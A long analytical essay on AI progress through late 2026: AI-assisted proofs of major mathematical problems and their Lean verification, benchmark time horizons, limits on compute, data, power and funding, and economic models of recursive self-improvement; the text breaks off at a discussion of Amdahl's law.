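In late 2025, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* asked why no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any academic field. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Kucharski reports in *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence* that the mathematician Tim Gowers said he would have recommended the paper on the disproof to a leading journal without hesitation if a person had written it.

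Bigger claims followed in the autumn, and some are much better verified than others. Most come with a proof written in Lean, a programming language whose software checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Lean doesn't check that the statement proved matches the intended problem, so somebody has to confirm that separately.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density, they are:

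∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid in three dimensions that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blowup. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each.

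On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a blowup can occur. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and Astra took another 17 hours to produce the Lean version. The proof uses a smooth outside force. Clay's official wording allows this, but Scientific American reported that many experts had in mind the problem without a force.

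Three days later, Clay said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would take its time over the review, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one, so the Lean check doesn't show that the written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

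On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted an AI-assisted paper claiming a blowup with no outside force. The release was missing a file of numerical data that the proof needs, so nobody else can fully check the result until they publish the file.

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which starts from this sum:

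ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers s for which the sum has no finite value. Riemann thought that every s for which ζ(s) = 0, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes below any given number stays as close as possible to the standard estimate.

Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs accepted the proof. Two of those programs have themselves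 been proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. The certification also covers whether the statement was the right one, although Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had confirmed this.

The verified code also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for one family of related functions, though not the broadest version, as unwire.hk reported in *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026). Clay's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, but this isn't a sign of doubt, because Clay considers a prize only after a proof has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. Singal reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that experts have stood by the proof despite one widely shared claim to have refuted it.

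The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved, as far as anyone can tell, but no person has read and understood the whole argument.

A third claim is more disputed. In October, OpenAI said that a model had solved the first half of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the claim on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. They said they didn't fully understand the written proof. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit denies that the proof solves half of the problem and sees little new in it.

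### New concepts or new combinations

Several of these results completed programmes that people had begun. Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, wrote that Alpöge and Buckmaster's earlier result on fluids without viscosity took an approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa further than those two had. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the proof for the Navier–Stokes equations without an external force as following one of the routes that experts expected. The Yang–Mills proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. Persistence and wide reading could explain much of this success without any new concepts.

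The Riemann proof is harder to classify. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao said in March that such a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A new connection would be a combination of existing concepts. Tao's first impression suggests that the proof is a connection, since he thought it drew on the full power of the Langlands program, a large body of theory that links number theory to other fields.

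In an account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he started from a simplified case that combined two quite different ideas, one of them new, and found the right setting in which to extend it. Claude then supplied important steps. In particular, the argument applies a certain transformation repeatedly, and Claude proposed applying it √X times for a sum of length X, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. That is an original idea by any ordinary standard. Whether it is a new concept may become clear only after people have simplified the proof.

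The length of the proof may be a sign of poor abstraction. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* notes that language models often fail to abstract when they write programs, repeating the same function several times instead of defining it once. Alpöge has admitted that his code "is full of garbage", and he expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary. However, nobody had asked for a tidy proof, and Lean code is always long.

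### Proving things and asking questions

Three months before the Riemann proof, Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that even perfect automation of proof would leave the most important work undone. There are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe, so a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would still never find the interesting ones by trying them in order. People somehow find good questions without considering most of the bad ones.

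Ord uses a count of information to show how much a mathematician has already contributed by giving a model a well-chosen problem. If a theorem takes 200 bits to state, the question of whether it is true contains 199 of them, and the answer adds only one. The count leaves out the work of finding the proof, which can be immense, so it doesn't show that asking the question is harder than proving the theorem.

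Ord values opening new fields even more. Euclid could have understood the basic ideas of curved or four-dimensional geometry in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. Ord sees little evidence either way on whether AI can do such work. No good test for it exists, so developers also have no score to train on.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, agrees that AI has progressed faster on work that a computer can check. But he argues, against Ord, that the ability to ask powerful questions may matter less than it seems, because AI solved a Millennium problem without needing it. OpenAI's staff, however, chose the problem, gave different groups of agents different versions of it, and moved more agents to the problem once it looked promising.

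Asking and proving are harder to separate inside a long proof, because someone who proves a difficult theorem has to decide which smaller statements are worth proving on the way. Claude's suggestion about the √X steps was a choice of this kind. So AI systems do seem to ask good questions when a larger goal determines what would be useful. Ord's doubt still applies to questions that don't serve an existing goal. The mathematician Ken Ono told Epoch AI, in *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, that mathematicians going beyond the known literature are "hallucinating" and are occasionally right. If so, the hard part is judging which guesses deserve years of work.

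### Long and messy work

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task they can complete. It times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to a model. The chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task, and β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. With β = 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks only a quarter as long as h. The horizon measures difficulty by how long the work takes a person, and the model may take far less time.

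In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, and its Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16. METR has since corrected its method, which reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. It also considers values above 16 hours unreliable, because its current tasks are too short to measure them. The test can therefore no longer show whether the trend is speeding up or levelling off.

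A program can score METR's tasks, and most of them state clearly what counts as success. Ordinary work is often messier. In METR's original 2025 study, models did worse on tasks with vaguer goals or less feedback, although they were improving about as fast on those tasks as on the others. Work that passes an automatic test can also fall short of what an employer wants. METR reported in March 2026 that people who maintain open-source software would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

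The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025, comes closer to paid work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, including product animations, architectural plans and small games. A typical project had taken a person more than 11 hours. The AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5, which has a time horizon of more than three hours, succeeded on 1.7%. Many of the projects involve video, design or three-dimensional models, which METR's tasks largely leave out.

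Newer models have replaced all of those agents, so the 2.5% figure doesn't measure what AI can do now. The comparison still shows that agents that can complete long software tasks can't necessarily complete other work of similar length.

Research is a more telling test of whether AI could improve itself, because it requires judgement as well as engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, so the answers couldn't be in the training data. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the two papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

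Two cases are a small sample, and the judges may have been less open to a different approach because they had already answered the questions themselves. Stronger models have also appeared since July. But the agents failed at the part that no program could score, and the same weakness would explain why progress has been so much faster in mathematics than in general paid work. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will still struggle to plan a wedding when they can solve the hardest mathematical problems.

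### How much of the progress came from scale

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academic researchers. Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. At the time, no system had scored as high as 5% on ARC-AGI-2, and no language model had proved or disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture.

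Later expert forecasts have already proved too cautious. Understanding AI reports that Tao had recently speculated an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. These errors are a reason to put less weight on confident predictions of what AI won't do soon, but they don't show that the 76% were wrong, since proving theorems isn't AGI. In a July 2026 conversation with Wiblin, Ord still thought AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

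The respondents may be right, but that would offer sceptics little support, because they were asked about current approaches, and approaches have changed. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model to that point, scored about 10% on ARC-AGI-1. The reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% two months earlier, after reinforcement learning had trained it to work through problems at length. On that test, a new way of using computation achieved far more than a larger pretrained network did.

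But each new method has needed a great deal of computation. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens while working on the Navier–Stokes problem, or about 13 million for each of the 10,000 agents. The company attributes its success partly to a new model whose results had suddenly improved, but it hasn't said how much of that improvement came from scale. Using different software around the model raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9% without further training.

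## How far computing power, data, energy and money can grow

The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The scaling hypothesis depends on such growth lasting until models become generally intelligent. Nobody knows how much computation that would take, but researchers can estimate how much more the world can supply.

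### What five more years would require

Genewein and colleagues estimate roughly tenfold yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying the growth of three factors. If each factor kept growing at the same rate for five years, the totals would be as follows.

| | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 1.5 times | 7.6 times |
| Spending | 2.5 times | 98 times |
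| Physical computation (the two above multiplied) | 3.75 times | 740 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | 240 times |
| Effective compute | 11.25 times | 180,000 times |

Spending growth is likely to slow first. Computation per dollar has improved at about the same rate for six decades, but spending can't outgrow the economy for long. The world's capital spending on AI will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Ninety-eight times that would be $98 trillion, which is nearly the whole world economy. A single developer's spending has more room to grow. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, and 98 times that would be $4.9 trillion.

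*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1, while Epoch AI now puts the factor at 3.5. Chip performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.49 a year, which together with Epoch AI's estimate accounts for the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. If spending is growing at the higher rate, the money would run out sooner.

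If spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms could still increase effective compute 4.5-fold a year. Over five years, that would multiply it by about 1,800 instead of 180,000. Algorithms might also improve more slowly, since researchers need computation for their experiments.

Developers have also been training models for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But a model that takes too long to train will be out of date when it's finished, because better methods appear during the run. If runs stop getting longer, Epoch AI expects that the growth of training compute could slow after 2027, unless developers add chips faster.

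### When the text runs out

In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would be training on roughly the whole stock of public human text at some point between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from August 2024, builds on that work. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, D training tokens suit a model with D/20 parameters. With six FLOP per parameter per token, the computation C is:

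C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 D²

Quadrupling the computation therefore requires only twice as much text. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion once duplicates were removed. That is a little over 30 times as much, or about five doublings. With computation growing fourfold a year, developers would need all of that text by about 2029, for a training run of nearly 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

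The size of the stock is very uncertain. It could be as low as 100 trillion tokens, counting only existing collections of web pages, or as high as 3,000 trillion with private text included. The formula gives a maximum run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the low figure, only six times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and 2.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP for the high one. Developers who train smaller models on more text would also run out of text at a lower level of computation. At 100 tokens per parameter, 500 trillion tokens would support only 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

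Developers can stretch the supply of text by training on it several times, though much of the web isn't worth training on at all. FineWeb, a public collection of web text, leaves out about 85% of its source material. Images and video could add the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens, if each image or second of video is worth 22 tokens of text. Epoch AI calls the 22-token figure an extremely rough guess and gives a range of 2 to 290. It also doubts that images and video would improve reasoning much.

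### Training on what models produce

Models can also write new training data. Epoch AI's 2024 study estimates how much computation this would take for a new model with ten times the training compute of the existing one. Letting the existing model work step by step takes about ten times as much computation per answer, but raises the quality to roughly what a model with ten times the training compute would produce. Writing a full training set this way would take about as much computation as training the new model on it, so the total would double. In 2024, nobody had shown that this worked for pretraining a leading model. There was a precedent in games, where DeepMind used about 100 times as much computation to generate games for AlphaGo Zero as to train its network.

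The main worry is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models get steadily worse. In the simplest case, someone draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, fits a new bell curve to them, draws 100 numbers from that one, and so on. Each fit loses on average 1% of the variance, a measure of how widely the numbers spread. After 100 rounds, only 37% of the variance remains on average, and the rare values have mostly disappeared. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues reported a similar decline when they repeatedly retrained a small language model on text from its previous version. The damage was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original human text.

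Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't throw away their old data. In a simple statistical model, they showed that when each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. When the data accumulates, the nth generation adds only 1/n² as much error as the first, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error. Their experiments with small language models also showed no collapse when the data accumulated.

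Collapse in the strict sense therefore looks avoidable, but generated data will improve a model only if something separates good outputs from bad ones. Outside mathematics and code, another model often does this, and Epoch AI warns that the quality of generated data may stop improving if that model makes mistakes. If generated data replaces human text as smoothly as Genewein and colleagues think it might, a shortage of text would mostly increase spending on computation. But the shortage could also widen the gap between mathematics and less checkable work, because human text is hardest to replace where no program can check the result.

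### Data centres, electricity and chips

Researchers measure the computing power of AI data centres in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, equals about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. If the whole site ran at 40% of its peak speed for 100 days, it would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, ten times the estimate for training Grok 4.

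*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months. Epoch AI reports that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the record would reach 6 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by then, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million, which would mean a doubling time of about 11 months. Someone may still announce a larger site, but little time remains, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

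The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes. In January 2026, the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July, they needed tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that all data centres, including those not used for AI, would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than double their 2024 use. That is an average of 108 gigawatts, and a little under 3% of the world's electricity.

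The world can generate that much power, but getting it to data centres takes time. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but that new transmission lines in the United States take about ten. Plants wait an average of five years for a connection to the grid. Epoch AI expected power for a training run to cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, which developers could afford, but paying more doesn't speed up the planning of transmission lines by much. Some companies have instead bought power from plants next to their data centres.

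In 2024, the tightest limits on chip production were fast memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to the processor. Suppliers had already sold nearly all the fast memory they would make until 2026. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60% a year. Since 2024, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of Google's own chips shipped through its supplier Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

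Demand has grown even faster. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending wasn't buying enough computing power. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the price of renting chips had been falling about 30% a year, but rose 30% in four months early in 2026. Higher prices encourage manufacturers to expand, but they also mean each new training run competes with paying customers for the same chips.

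### The 2024 forecast so far

In August 2024, Epoch AI forecast that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It started from the largest runs of the time, about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, extrapolated fourfold yearly growth for six years, and checked the result against four limits.

| Limit | Largest run it would allow in 2030, in FLOP | Developments since |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | OpenAI's data centre capacity tripled in 2025 to 1.9 gigawatts |
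| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Yearly growth of about 2.5 times in new computing power; the forecast implied 1.9 to 2.9 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Reinforcement learning has taken a larger share of training |
| Delays between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Still far above any known run |

The last limit comes from delays that adding chips doesn't remove. A network has to work through its layers in order and through one batch of data after another, and chips need time to exchange results at each layer. A very large model could therefore take years to train, however many chips it used. Epoch AI put this limit at least 15 times above its main forecast.

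Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts of power. Meta trained Llama 3.1 in 2024 with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much computation, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long, which together reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. Epoch AI thought a leading American company could probably assemble 8 gigawatts for a single run by 2030, spread over several sites. OpenAI now forecasts internally that its total capacity will be in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. That total includes power for serving customers, but it would still put the company well ahead of what Epoch AI's forecast required.

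The supply of chips is also on course. Epoch AI calculated that the forecast training run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and that the world would need about 100 million in total for one company to get that many. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, roughly two-thirds of them that year. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold each year, the total would pass 100 million during 2027.

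The inputs have kept up with the forecast, but nobody outside the companies can confirm that the largest training runs have. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, was ahead of the fourfold trend. Epoch AI still lists it as the largest known run, but by late 2026 the trend implies a run of more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers may well have passed that without disclosing it.

### Paying for further growth

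Most of the money comes from the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives their capital spending as $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Analysts expect it to reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay roughly level until 2030. If they are right, the total computing power of the chips bought each year would grow by a factor of only about 1.5 a year after 2027, because the growth would come only from better chips. But analysts' forecasts have been too low before. According to The Next Web (2026), their average forecast of AI capital spending for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

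Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle can't pay for this growth from their existing businesses for much longer. Epoch AI found that their combined capital spending was growing about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations grew about 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash in the third quarter of 2026. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from* reports that Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares, and others have sold bonds. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argued from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to hold developers back. But investors have to believe that AI revenue will eventually cover the cost.

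So far, the leading developers' revenue has grown about as fast as the cost of training. Todd calculates that their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at a yearly rate of 8 times in early 2026. Much of the increase came from Anthropic, whose annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. OpenAI's revenue has grown more steadily, at about 3.4 times a year since it reached $1 billion, according to Epoch AI.

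These rates give a rough idea of how many more tenfold increases in computation a developer's revenue could pay for. Suppose a developer starts with revenue of $45 billion a year and always spends the same share of it on computation. If revenue grew 3.4 times a year for four years, it would reach $6 trillion, a tenth of what the world pays its workers. With chips improving 1.49 times a year, that would buy about 660 times as much computation, or 2.8 tenfold increases. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* describes a more ordinary slowdown, in which revenue triples in the first year, doubles in the second, and then grows by 50% and by 20–30%. Revenue would then reach about $500 billion after four years, and computation would grow about 55 times, or 1.7 tenfold increases.

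The 2030 forecast is about 400 times the computation used to train Grok 4. If the largest training run of 2026 was about the size of Grok 4's, the slower path would fall well short of the forecast by 2030, and the faster one would just exceed it. But the faster path assumes that AI already does a large amount of the world's paid work, so models would have to become much more useful before the computation needed to make them so is available. Investors can partly make up for this by paying for computation in advance, as they do now.

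### A slowdown, but not a stop

Leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the chip industry has grown by taking a larger share of its output. OpenAI and Anthropic used an estimated 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their computing power every year while the world tripled its own, Epoch AI calculates that they would use about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. Fourfold annual growth would then require spending to multiply by about 2.7 each year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to $19 trillion in 2030.

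Epoch AI therefore concluded in May 2026 that the growth of computation "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". This seems to conflict with its *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, which argued that scaling was likely to continue through 2030. Epoch AI's 2024 study had dealt mainly with technical feasibility and left open whether anyone would pay. The 2026 estimate gives more weight to funding and seems to be the better guide to the years after 2027.

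None of these limits would stop growth. With a fixed budget and chips improving at the present rate, a developer could still afford a training run with ten times the computation after just under six years. If training computation grew fivefold a year, the same increase would take 17 months. Companies would also still have the chips they had already bought and could keep improving their algorithms.

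The evidence is strongest for the next two years, because many of the data centres are already under construction. Epoch AI sees hints that growth in new chip capacity has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Nearly all the measurements here come from Epoch AI, so they can't independently confirm its forecasts. Genewein and colleagues think the present pace might continue until at least the end of the decade, but consider it just as possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by then.

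## What a self-accelerating loop of AI research would require

If spending and chip supply grow more slowly after 2027, as Epoch AI expects, AI progress will depend more on better software. AI systems could write some of that software, helping to build better AI systems that could then help more. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could keep speeding up, settle at a steady pace or gradually slow down, depending on how much each improvement helps with the next.

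### Good's argument and its missing premise

I. J. Good thought that once a machine could design better machines than people can, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument more carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at the human level, "AI+" for one above that level, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. His premises are that people will build AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after, and that AI++ will follow soon after that. Each premise allows for exceptions, such as a war or a decision to stop.

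The last premise is the hardest to defend. AI+ would be better than people at designing machines, so it could presumably design something better than itself, but even an endless series of improvements can add up to very little. Suppose the first new machine is 10% better than its designer, the next is 5% better than that, and the next 2.5%, with the gain halving each time. No machine in the series would be more than about 21% better than the original designer. If every machine were instead 10% better than the last, the fiftieth would be about 117 times as good as the original designer.

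Chalmers, unlike Good, stated the premise that rules out the disappointing series. The premise, which he called the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He found it plausible because fairly small differences in ability between people seem to make enormous differences to what they can design. Most people invent nothing comparable to the computer, which Alan Turing helped to invent. However, that comparison covers only the human range, so it gives little reason to expect the same pattern far above it.

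Proportionate gains wouldn't be an explosion either if each took as long as the last, since an improvement of 10% every year is ordinary exponential growth. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write that even fully automating AI research may not cause an explosion, because ideas may become harder to find or the research may be held up by the need for something AI can't supply.

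### How AI could improve AI

Genewein and colleagues describe three kinds of recursive improvement, by analogy with human evolution. In the genetic kind, AI systems improve the code and design of their successors, including network architectures, training methods and chips. In the cultural kind, they produce proofs, software tools and training data that later systems can reuse. AlphaZero improved this way, learning from its own games while its design stayed the same. In the cooperative kind, AI agents specialise and use the resources they save to run more agents.

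Human genes change slowly, so most of the recent growth in what people can do has come from culture and cooperation. AI systems can quickly edit their own designs, the equivalent of their genes, so this kind of change may matter much more for them. Cooperation has contributed less so far, because today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel and their specialisation is often superficial.

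AI has already made small improvements to AI training. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, found algorithms that cut a language model's training time by 1% (Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). The field roughly triples training efficiency each year, and matching that would take about 110 savings of this size.

### The growth equation

Economists studying the loop usually start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

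dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · R^λ

Here A is software efficiency, or how much a given amount of computation can achieve. R is research input, such as the number of researchers, and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0.5, once efficiency has quadrupled, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage gain they did before.

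Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives:

dA/dt = c′ · A^(1+k), where k = λ − β

The percentage growth rate is then c′ · A^k, which rises as A grows if k is positive, stays constant if k is zero and falls if k is negative. Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is above 1, doubling research produces more than enough extra efficiency to double research again.

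Starting from efficiency A₀ and an initial growth rate g, the solution is:

A(t) = A₀ · (1 − k·g·t)^(−1/k)

If efficiency initially triples each year, g is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A small difference in k then leads to very different results.

| Years | Efficiency gain if k = −0.1 | Efficiency gain if k = 0 | Efficiency gain if k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 times | 3 times | 3.2 times |
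| 2 | 7.3 times | 9 times | 12 times |
| 5 | 80 times | 243 times | 2,900 times |
| 8 | 550 times | 6,600 times | 1.5 billion times |
| 10 | 1,700 times | 59,000 times | No finite value |

With k at 0.1, the formula reaches infinity after 1/(k·g), or about nine years. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense. After one year, though, the three paths are so close that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference, so nobody could tell from that year's progress whether an explosion had begun.

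### Measuring the returns to research

If efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho applied this method to the American economy in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Productivity grew 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research input grew 5.15% a year, which gives r ≈ 0.27. A more careful statistical fit gave about 0.25. With r that low, research across the economy as a whole would be far from sustaining its own growth.

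Software seems to offer better returns. Erdil and colleagues also studied Stockfish, a free chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They converted its rising playing strength into savings in computation, counting a gain of 100 rating points as about equal to doubling the computer's speed. They measured research input by the number of tests that volunteers' computers ran each day on proposed changes. The result was r = 0.83, just too low for acceleration.

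*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares this with later estimates for AI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how quickly efficiency doubled in several fields with how quickly research input grew. Davidson and Thomas Houlden based their central estimate on computer vision, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made estimates for both vision and language. Tadepalli looked mainly at the computation a finished model needs to reach a fixed score on science questions, since that determines how many AI researchers a chip can run. He combined several estimates and put efficiency growth at about 2.5 times a year, while research staff grew about 2.4 times.

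| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly answering with language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

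Most of the central estimates of r for AI are slightly above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. The estimates also depend heavily on how research input is measured. A narrow count, such as the people working on the leading chess programs, may grow much faster than a count of everyone working on game-playing software, and so give a lower r. Erdil and colleagues found only weak evidence that the usual measure of research input affected productivity in the American economy.

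The date of a singularity depends on k, which equals β(r − 1). Estimating it therefore requires β as well as r, and β is much harder to measure. In the American data, research input and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of figures help separate λ from β only about as much as three independent observations would.

The AI estimates also come from years when developers were buying more chips and hiring more people. If the extra chips produced some of the progress, r could have been above 1 in those years and the loop could still fail on fixed hardware.

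### Tasks that still need people

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI does all of the research. If people still do part of it, research input grows more slowly than efficiency. A simple way to estimate the effect is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for programs that can only partly run in parallel:

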